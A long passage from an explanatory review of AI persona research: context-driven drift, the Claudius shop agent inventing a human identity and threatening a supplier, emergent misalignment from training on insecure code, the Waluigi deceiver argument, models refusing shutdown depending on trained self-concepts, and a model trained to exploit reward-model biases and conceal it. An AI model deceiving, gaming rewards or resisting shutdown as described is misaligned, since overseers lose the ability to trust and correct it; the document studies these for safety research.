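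The team gave 23 models from ten organisations one long session of 9,643 agent steps, most of them at 12 points. Seventeen models drifted by at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.23 to 1.40. Claude Opus 4.1 did not drift, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already stating preferences freely and its score had little room to fall. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no difference.

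Claude had written the session's replies, so most of the 23 models were continuing another model's work. The result shows that the models pick up the manner of a transcript they continue, but not that each would drift during its own session.

Drift appeared early. In Sonnet 4.5 the gap was already 0.68 after one step, while Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none after five steps and 0.68 after 25. The team also tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, and the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly later. Compaction made little difference, since the gap changed by an average of −0.03 across the 169 compactions, within the 0.08 margin the team had set in advance as negligible.

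The drift starts early, which makes it unlikely to come from a long shared history, and another control tested this directly. A shuffled version of the session and a session from somebody else's project each moved Sonnet 5 about as far as the real session did. The average differences were under 0.02, compared with a total gap of 0.165. If hours of debugging with one particular user had made the model more personal, shuffling should have weakened the effect, because the story no longer makes sense, and the session from another project should not have produced it at all.

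The cause therefore seems to be something that working sessions have in common, such as their subject or their manner. This is consistent with the idea that the kind of text in the context selects the character. That idea may also explain why compaction does so little, since a summary of coding followed by more coding is still text about coding. However, we can infer little about Smallville's design from this result, because a coding transcript is not a curated store of one character's memories, and nobody had assigned these models a trait for such a store to preserve.

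The size of the effect depends heavily on which model judges it. For Sonnet 5, five judge models gave average gaps from −0.12 to +0.17, with a consensus of 0.04. The differences between the tested models are more reliable, and they are large even among recent ones. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed, so the drifted models still identified themselves as AI systems, but they were more likely to talk about themselves as if they had tastes and experiences.

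In some settings this is a practical problem. When the team asked Sonnet 4.6 for a single command with no introduction, its answer at one late point was about 14 times as long after the real session as after filler. The session had no effect on length when the instruction specified the exact output, such as one word.

### A reminder and its placebos

Ding and colleagues could undo most of the drift with an "anchor" of about 78 tokens, placed between the session and the question. One message reminded the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. Another asked for one-line commands without commentary and gave an example. The software also supplied the model's brief acknowledgements.

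The placebos had the same four-message format but covered an irrelevant topic, such as converting two kilometres to metres. The team compared them in ten sessions with Sonnet 5.

| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

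Every placebo raised the score, so part of the anchor's effect comes from inserting any short, orderly exchange. The rest comes from the anchor's content, which nearly gives the model the answer. If the anchor states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the model then denies having a favourite kind of code, it has followed a recent instruction. This doesn't show whether its earlier character has returned in any wider sense. In a separate test of strict output formats, which the anchor never mentioned, Sonnet 5 complied 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. The reminder about identity therefore added nothing measurable beyond the placebo's effect in that test.

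The anchor's effect lasted much longer than that of the reminders in the ADHD experiment, probably because the anchor stayed in the context, whereas the software in that experiment deleted each reminder after one reply. Scores were still near the maximum about 100 messages after the anchor.

Changing the model's internals was less successful. The team pushed the activations of an open-weight model, Qwen 3 32B, back towards the Assistant along the Assistant Axis. This restored the model's position on the axis but not its scores, so the two measures seem to capture different kinds of drift.

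### The shopkeeper in a blazer

The best-known case of an agent losing its character has no experimental control. In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its history was too long for the context, so it had tools for writing notes and checking them later. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of its system prompt, including the sentence "You are the owner of a vending machine."

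On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

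Then Claudius noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what had triggered the episode or how Claudius had recovered. It added that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

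On the context account, the prompt is a likely cause. Nearly all the shop owners in a model's training text are people, who sign contracts and wear clothes. Once Claudius mentioned Sarah, each new claim would have made the next more likely, and an April Fool's joke is a plausible way for such a story to end. But an unchanging prompt cannot explain why the trouble started that afternoon.

According to the memory account, a false entry in an agent's notes could sustain a false belief. But the one false entry that Anthropic describes came at the end, just before Claudius returned to normal. It may have helped Claudius recover, or Claudius may have written it because it was already recovering. Rerunning copies of Claudius from 31 March, some without their notes and some with a prompt that called them AI shopkeepers, could have tested both the memory account and the prompt account.

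### How a similar failure was traced

In a later incident, in February 2026, an always-on personal assistant called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received an ordinary greeting from its user on the chat service Discord. It replied as though Paul were somebody else and said that it had no direct access to Discord. It had been answering a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro at first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had gradually displaced the persona, a plausible but wrong explanation (*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, 2026).

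He replayed the incident from a backup of the whole system. With Paul's description in the system prompt, the agent stayed in character in all 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation. The fault was in the software, which supplied the description when a session began but left it out on every later turn. The conversation was still in the context, but the system prompt had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478.

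Fraile Navarro then tested the description and the heartbeats separately. None of 20 sessions failed when the software supplied the description on every turn. When it supplied the description only on the first turn, 37 of 40 failed, and one heartbeat was as harmful as 15. Restoring the description brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it. But when the first turn was a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, rather than a heartbeat, none of 20 sessions showed an obvious failure after the description was removed.

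Some agents resumed normal conversation but no longer identified as their original character. In the real incident, the agent went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted it ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate"). The same message restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 answered mainly as Paul. The rest answered as Claude, some adding that Paul was the bot's name. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. A return to normal conversation, which is all that anyone observed of Claudius's recovery, is therefore weak evidence that the original character has come back.

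The tests covered only one model and one set of software, but they show that a model can have text about a character in its context without speaking as that character. The history still contained text about Paul when the model began speaking as Claude, the default assistant. The model's training and the rest of the system prompt, which came with the software, could each have favoured Claude, and the tests did not separate their effects. The practical lesson for engineers is to check what the software sends to the model. Another user of the same software reported the same fault three months later, and its developers fixed it by supplying the description on every turn.

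### Changing the file, the model or the memories

Paul ran on a customised version of OpenClaw, a program for always-on agents that keeps their characters in ordinary text files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), SOUL.md sets out the agent's persona, tone and limits, and MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. OpenClaw is supposed to put these files into the context on every turn, although it leaves MEMORY.md out of group chats. The default SOUL.md describes the files to the model as "your memory" and "how you persist", and the agent can edit them.

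In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) varied the persona file and the model separately in working agents. For a week they ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Four agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different persona files. The average length of their posts and comments ranged from 9 words for "Oracle" to 261 for "Explainer", compared with 92 for an agent with the default file. With four other models, all using the default file, the average ranged from 96 words for GPT 5.4 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7.

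Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file is the strongest influence. But Oracle's file included an instruction to speak rarely, and four similar personas would have produced a much smaller range. The team ran only one agent of each kind, so they could not measure how much two identical agents would differ. They also gave the agents different recurring instructions, telling the persona agents to act according to their SOUL.md personality and the agents with other models just to engage with the platform.

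Memory had no consistent effect on how many communities an agent posted in. Among agents that had to check each action first, the one with memory posted in four communities and the one without posted in eleven. The team suggests this is because memory creates habits. Among agents free to use their own judgement, the one with memory posted in eight and the one without posted in five.

Some engineers go further and define an agent by its files. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the lasting agent as its identity, memory and working code, so by definition it remains the same agent when it changes models. The paper treats how faithfully a model enacts the stored identity as a separate question.

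Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) investigated that question in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* by giving three models the same persona and memories. The persona was a workplace assistant that never bends the rules, and its memories described three occasions when it had resisted pressure to bend them. The models then faced workplace dilemmas in which someone pushed them to break a rule.

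| Model | Complied without persona and memories | Complied with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |

The added text clearly helped Gemma and had no detectable effect on the other two. Kang and colleagues count switching between DeepSeek and GLM as preserving the agent's identity, because the two behaved alike with the same text. They also behaved alike without it, so the text may not have caused the similarity. Asking the models would not have revealed this, since all three promised strong compliance in every run. However, the tests lasted only three turns, and the researchers wrote the memories themselves.

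Agents' self-written memories had a larger effect in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026). Fifty agents with fixed personas, all running on one Qwen model, wrote their own memories while they chatted on three invented social networks. The team ran the same world ten times, which Park and colleagues had not done with Smallville. In every run, agents first chatted with many partners, then settled into a few lasting pairs. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as chance would predict, even after accounting for some agents being more sociable. So some of the friendships in a single run reflect the characters involved, while others arose by chance.

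In a separate world, the team added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then copied agents and swapped one part in each copy. An ordinary agent that kept its persona but received the authoritarian's memories moved about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian on personality questionnaires. One that kept its memories but received the authoritarian persona moved almost as far. The two shifts add up to more than 100%, probably because the memories, which the authoritarian had written, already contained much of its persona. All 20 pairs tested used the same authoritarian, so a milder character's memories might matter less.

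The team also swapped two agents' memories and conversations in a running world. From its next turn, an agent with another's history behaved like that other agent, despite its own persona prompt. Because the memories and the recent conversation were swapped together, it is unclear which of them caused the change. Apparently, no published test has let a deployed agent rewrite its own persona file while researchers changed the file and the model independently. Wilson and colleagues locked their agents' persona files because earlier agents that could edit theirs had drifted and become hostile.

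## Evidence that training places a character in the model's weights

A chatbot has a fairly definite character even when its context holds little more than a new user's question and it has no memory store. It is polite, eager to help and quick to call itself an AI. Most of that character must therefore come from the weights rather than from a prompt or a memory architecture. Paul's lapses into speaking as Claude also suggested this.

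Marks and colleagues explain how the character got into the weights with their persona selection model. In this model, a network learns to write many characters during pre-training, the first round of training on ordinary text, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the network has to keep track of both characters' aims. A post-training example pairs a message with a reply from the Assistant. To predict its effect, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply to that message, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

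They compare this to updating on evidence. For a message *x* and a reply *y*:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | c, x)

Here *c* is a character that the Assistant might be. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the Assistant has a 99% chance of being a conscientious programmer and a 1% chance of being a saboteur. A conscientious programmer leaves a certain security hole in the code 2% of the time, and a saboteur does so 50% of the time. Each reply with the hole multiplies the odds that the Assistant is a saboteur by 25, so one such reply raises the probability from 1% to 20%, and a second raises it to 86%. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters write it, so the odds barely change.

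This arithmetic is only a rough guide. Applied strictly to thousands of replies containing insecure code, it would leave no doubt that the Assistant was a saboteur, yet models trained on such replies still answer most questions acceptably. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### What changes about transience

The persona selection model keeps janus's distinction between a language model and the characters it writes. Without the chat format, the language model often doesn't write as the Assistant. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the words "Please write me a poem about cats" as part of a programming notebook file when they were the whole prompt and nothing marked them as a user's turn.

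However, the Assistant is more persistent than janus's characters, because post-training changes how likely each character is in every later text, while a prompt does so for only one.

Post-training also narrows the range of voices. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared open-weight models before and after post-training on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned human replies about as much probability as their own, while the post-trained versions assigned much more to their own. The team argues that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of the context. Experiments with insecure code favour a weaker claim by Marks and colleagues, that training leaves a range of possible Assistants and the context still selects among them.

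### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

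Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect.

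The team also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. This training also led to broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. Some of these models' private reasoning included references to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". This would be expected if the model could already write several characters who give bad advice and the reward made those characters more likely.

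The change was easy to reverse. Misalignment in GPT-4o fell to 0.1% after 35 small training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% after the same number on correct health advice. This is consistent with the model switching between existing characters, although any shallow change to the weights might be equally easy to undo.

### When the user asks for insecure code

If training examples act as evidence about the Assistant, training on insecure code should harm the model's behavior less when the users in the examples ask for that code. Betley and colleagues tested this by keeping the code and rewriting the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on the rewritten examples behaved well on the standard questions.

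Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the original tests had missed some misalignment. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code, and misalignment was again close to zero on the standard questions. When they added a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, misalignment rose to 7.1%. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

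Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python text, the rate was 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". Training puts the character into the weights, and a cue in the context brings it out, so neither the weights nor the prompt alone would reveal it.

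In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant, then tested it without the prompt. The model still wrote insecure code, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared. A prompt saying that the code often had subtle errors also worked. A similarly worded prompt that mentioned no errors did not work, so the benefit depended on what the prompt said.

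Marks and colleagues explain this by what the prompt implies about the Assistant, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that needs no character. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, the training examples are less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. To show this, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt that told it to speak Spanish. Without the prompt, the trained model often used capitals but almost never answered in Spanish.

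The two explanations can be combined, since a character is one thing that can make a behaviour likely. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in the equivalent test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

Another of their results is harder to explain in terms of personas. Training GPT-4.1 to express odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some emergent misalignment. The model may associate strange tastes with unpleasant people, but that explanation would have been harder to propose before seeing the result.

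### Finding characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the misaligned character in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. The team trained the autoencoder on pre-training text, then compared GPT-4o's features before and after the model was trained on bad advice.

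Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most on the test questions. They tested each one by adding it to the activations, *h*:

*h* ← *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. If a feature contributes to misalignment, a positive α should make the original model misbehave, and a negative α should make a misaligned model behave better.

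The team kept the ten features with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in pre-training text when morally questionable characters were speaking. Adding it made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character and make illegal suggestions more often, but it did not increase factual errors. A feature for sarcasm did increase them, so emergent misalignment seems to involve more than one character.

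The team chose these ten features because they affect misalignment, so the ordinary text that activates them is more informative than the effect itself. Most of the features concern sarcasm, fiction or disreputable speakers, rather than faulty code or mistaken facts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and adding a single one could make up to 62% of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that could account for the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

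The Assistant shares features with better-behaved characters too. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant Axis also exists in the base versions of the models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Post-training adds some new features, under 1% in one study they cite, often for refusals or questions about the model's emotions. They warn that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much is inherited.

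*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. This is a fair criticism of the labels. Adding a direction can show that it affects behaviour, but people chose the name "toxic persona" after reading examples, and "text that breaks the rules" might fit as well.

### Evidence about the speaker, or a side effect of training?

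Nadaf compares two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. On the *inference* account, bad advice is evidence about who is speaking, and the revised estimate of the speaker affects the model's answers on every subject. On the *accumulation* account, training strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour.

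Nadaf looked for persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a cautious one, so the difference in activations had to come from the description. The directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

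Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results seem to be strong evidence for the inference account, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so that behaviour couldn't spread to other answers. Nadaf found the directions in a post-trained model, so they may not come from pre-training.

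Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than Nadaf's controls could explain. The inference account predicts this, because someone who gives bad advice on several subjects is more likely to have a bad character than someone who is wrong about one. Requesting insecure code is known to reduce the misalignment that training on it causes, but it did not do so in this model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the unrequested code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the requested code. The accumulation account therefore remains possible, at least for a model of this size.

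### Learning a trait from a description

Training can change a character through descriptions as well as examples of behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. The prompt supplied only the name, so the trait had to come from the weights.

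*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding an assistant persona to the pre-training text. The persona followed a constitution, a written set of principles. The post-training data excluded every example that cited certain articles of the constitution, but the finished assistant still cited those articles, so it must have learned them in pre-training. Misalignment fell only when the post-training examples matched the earlier persona, which suggests that post-training has to connect the Assistant with a character the model has already learned.

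### Behaviour that fits less well

Chatbots sometimes behave in ways that don't resemble any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its private reasoning that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Certain meaningless strings of text can make models comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to imagine those strings persuading a person.

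Marks and colleagues compare these cases to a novelist who gives a character the wrong boiling point for water because the novelist doesn't know the right one. On this view, the model is still writing the Assistant, but badly. That is plausible for the arithmetic, but one could use the same defence to explain almost any strange behaviour.

A coin-flip test is harder to explain as bad writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's unfinished message rather than reply to it. In the message, the user promised to pose a dice problem if a coin came up heads and to request a plan for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, the base version typically gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. So the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's voice. They may have carried over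 from the character into the user's turn, or they may belong to the network more generally, which would matter for hidden goals.

### Can a character revise itself?

According to the persona selection model, training narrows down which character the Assistant is. Researchers who study AI self-models (an AI system's ideas about what it is) object that this would describe a person poorly. People also infer who they are from evidence, but that evidence includes memories of what they have done, and they can reflect on it and change their minds. An AI system with a record of its behaviour and the chance to reflect might also do more than settle on one of a fixed set of personalities.

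If such a system reflects on its situation, it may replace the self-image it borrowed from humans with a less familiar one. Most characters in pre-training text are people, with one body and one continuous life. A model can run as thousands of copies, and a user can rewind its conversation and try a different approach. A system that identifies with its weights might see their replacement as death, while one that identifies with the whole model family might see it as growing older.

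The two positions are closer than they appear. Marks and colleagues write that post-training both selects and refines a character. They also want developers to add new kinds of AI character to the training text, because few characters in fiction are comfortable with being switched off or existing as many copies.

Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that changing a model's idea of itself changes its choices. They trained five open-weight models to define "I" in five ways, making 25 versions. They trained each version on 1,200 questions and answers about its identity. The answers covered what "I" refers to and when it ends, but Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

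They then described a maintainer who proposed ending one thing, such as the current weights or the running process, and keeping the others. In a separate scenario, they asked each version whether an identical system running elsewhere was also itself.

| What "I" refers to | Change in how often it refused to end that thing (percentage points) | Said that an identical system was itself |
|---|---|---|
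| Weights | +45 | 70% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% |
| No added definition | – | under 1% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the training made the models less likely to refuse changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so it did not make them more protective in general. The versions that identified with their weights approved of their own shutdown and deletion 74% of the time if an identical system would take over, but 18% if the replacement was unrelated. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time in those two cases.

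These results support the objection's premise that a self-model affects behaviour. They are also compatible with persona selection. The training data contained no claim that a self is worth preserving, but most characters in ordinary text want to survive, and the models could have drawn on that. The experiment did not test reflection, because Hao and Ho supplied the definitions and the models had no past behaviour to examine. The models also chose between options in a written scenario, and those choices may not predict what they would do as agents.

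Reflection might not make a self-model more coherent either. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, a follow-up to experiments on AI identity, tested contradictory self-descriptions placed in system prompts. Models could still prefer these descriptions when offered a switch to a coherent one. This preference was weaker but still present in the more capable GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Testing the objection itself would require agents that accumulate a history. Experimenters could give copies of one agent the same record of its past behaviour, let only some of them write conclusions about it, and check whether those copies developed traits that the others did not. Another group of copies could write conclusions about a different agent's record, to show whether the content of the history mattered or just the act of reflecting.

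Such an agent would need a memory stream and reflections like those of Smallville's characters. A developer might also put its conclusions into the weights by training a model on its reflections. Marks and colleagues point out that text about earlier chatbots already enters the pre-training data of later models and appears to influence their characters. The answers that Hao and Ho used for training are much like Klaus's reflections, since both are plain statements about who somebody is. An engineer can delete one of Klaus's reflections, but can't do the same with a statement learned in training, because the weights don't store it as a separate entry.

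## Hidden goals: what each account predicts and what tests show

A hidden goal could be in any of four places. It could be in the model's weights, learned in training, and would then return in every new conversation. It could belong only to the character that the current text has prompted, and disappear with that text. It could be written in an agent's stored memories or plans. Or it could belong to an agent behind the character, which plays that character for reasons of its own.

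| Where the goal sits | Forum account | Memory-architecture account |
|---|---|---|
| Current character | Expected, since a prompt can call up a character with any aim | Possible, since a language model writes every line |
| Stored memories or plans | Would act as more context | Expected, since the design keeps aims in plain language |
| Trained weights | Not expected from prediction alone, left open for post-training | Outside the design, which takes the model as given |
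| Agent behind the character | Denied for base models | Outside the design |

The entries for the forum account mostly report claims by janus and by Shanahan and colleagues. Park and colleagues made no claims about concealed aims, so the right-hand column contains inferences from their design. Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, expect an assistant's aims to be mainly those of the trained Assistant but leave open whether anything behind the Assistant also has aims.

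### A liar with nobody behind it

A predictor that can write characters with any objective can write one who lies, but Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator itself is not a "Machiavellian entity" playing many parts to serve its own ends. When users trick a chatbot into making threats, it does so because its training text included people who make threats and the conversation made text from such a person likely. The threats don't reveal the model's true voice, because a base model doesn't have one.

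The same paper suggests how to tell a lie from a mistake. An investigator asks a question, then repeatedly discards the answer and samples a new one. A character that is making things up gives a different answer each time, while one that is sincerely wrong repeats itself. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup keeps naming France as champions. A liar may repeat itself too, but it often has to adapt the lie to the listener. Suppose a prompt sets up a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only a car's mileage and another knows only its age, so the dealer has to mislead them about different things. An investigator can expose the lie by playing both buyers.

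This works only if the lie varies, because a character that tells everybody the same cover story would look sincerely mistaken. A character can also do harm without a schemer behind it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user whom an agent has tricked into sending real money will take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a role.

### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo (2023) argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that making a chatbot good in some respect also makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the good-natured Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games.

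In Nardo's example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Someone who read only this exchange in a novel might guess that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a dictatorship that controls what people eat for breakfast. A good predictor would allow for that possibility, so Bob starts out as a mixture of a character who sincerely hates croissants and a rebel who pretends to. Nardo thinks such mixtures are common because rules tend to appear in text near descriptions of people breaking them. For example, a forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them. Stories also tend to give heroes an opposite, and once a prompt has described a character in detail, specifying the reverse takes very little extra information.

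The sum over characters shows how quickly the disguise can come off. Suppose that a character is honest with probability 95% and a deceiver with probability 5%. The honest character would write a certain hostile line with probability 0.001, and the deceiver would write it with probability 0.2. If the line appears, then:

P(deceiver | hostile line) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

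One line has raised the deceiver's probability from 5% to about 91%.

Nardo conjectured that such a change is also hard to reverse. A deceiver imitates an honest character, so polite lines never rule out a deceiver, but a single hostile line nearly rules out an honest character. A longer conversation gives a hostile line more chances to appear, so Nardo concluded that the chatbot would eventually turn into the deceiver and stay that way.

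The example supports part of this. If every line is either the hostile one or a polite one, a polite line lowers the deceiver's probability only from 5% to 4%, and it takes 24 polite lines to undo one hostile line. But the model writes the hostile line only 1.1% of the time. The deceiver's average probability after the next line, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is still 5% (0.01095 × 0.913 + 0.98905 × 0.0404). The average stays at 5% after every later line too, so a perfect predictor continuing its own text would settle on the deceiver in about 5% of conversations, no matter how long they ran.

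Readers made this objection in the comments, and others defended Nardo by noting that a model can process only a limited amount of text. Suppose the honest character always writes A, the deceiver writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. After ten As, the deceiver's probability is 1 in 1,025. If the model can process only ten lines, more As cannot lower that probability further, so a B will eventually appear. If the deceiver then switches to writing only B, the honest character never returns. The limit matters little for models that can process long texts, since 100 As could lower the probability to about 1 in 10^30. Nardo accepted that the objection was probably right about the mathematics, and that the change is not inevitable, because a conversation can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

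The evidence in the post came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In the examples Nardo had seen, it turned rude or rebellious and never became polite again. People had collected these examples because the chatbot behaved badly, so they cannot show how often it recovered. One reader who tried Nardo's own method of making ChatGPT break its rules got one harmful answer, after which ChatGPT returned to normal behaviour. Another participant asked how the reader knew that the well-behaved character wasn't a deceiver pretending. If good behaviour can always count as pretence, no conversation could count against the conjecture.

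Experiments show that models do not, in general, get stuck in bad personas. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a model playing a broker of inside information moved back towards the Assistant when asked ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with a little further training. Neither experiment involved a deceptive persona that had revealed itself, so Nardo's conjecture might still hold in that narrower case. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal mechanism for the conjectured effect, treating a model as a combination of personas and examining how they change when training constrains the whole model. This analysis can show how the effect might arise, but not how often it does.

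Nardo also doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, could remove deceivers, because a deceiver gives the answers that raters like. One reader replied that a character who behaves well in training and later rants about toaster ovens would also give those answers, yet nobody expects training to promote that character. Training strengthens a character only if the character influences the answers that people rate.

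### Aims that an agent writes down

Isabella's plan for a party was written in her memory stream, which the researchers could read but the other characters could not. A record of her planning a robbery would have been just as lasting and easy to read.

Some hidden goals are therefore easier to find because they are in written plans rather than in the model's weights. An engineer can search the memory store for a goal and see when it first appeared. But the model generates a saved plan by predicting likely text, and the plan may leave out what caused an action. The agreeableness of Smallville's characters, for example, probably came from the model's training rather than from the memories the researchers wrote for them.

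Private reasoning has the same weakness. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time. They also cite earlier work in which models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the prompt features that had biased their answers.

The record can also be false. If an agent acted on a saved promise it had never made, an engineer reading the store would learn the agent's real aim but be misled about where that aim came from.

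If deleting a written aim from a copy of the agent doesn't change the copy's behavior, something else is causing that behavior, perhaps another memory or the weights. Finding no suspicious plans in the memory store is much less informative than this test.

### A model trained to keep a secret

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked four teams of people to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

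The goal was to exploit flaws in a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. RLHF often uses these predictions in place of human ratings, so a model can learn to give answers that the reward model rates highly but people would not. The researchers invented 52 flaws, or biases, such as rating answers higher if they put country populations in brackets, use needless decimal places or recommend films.

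Training had three stages. The model first learned about the biases from made-up documents, then learned to exploit most of them, and finally learned to avoid admitting what it was doing. In the replication, the team left five biases out of the second stage, and the model exploited those too. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with the reward model rather than dozens of separate habits, although it had read about the five biases in the first stage.

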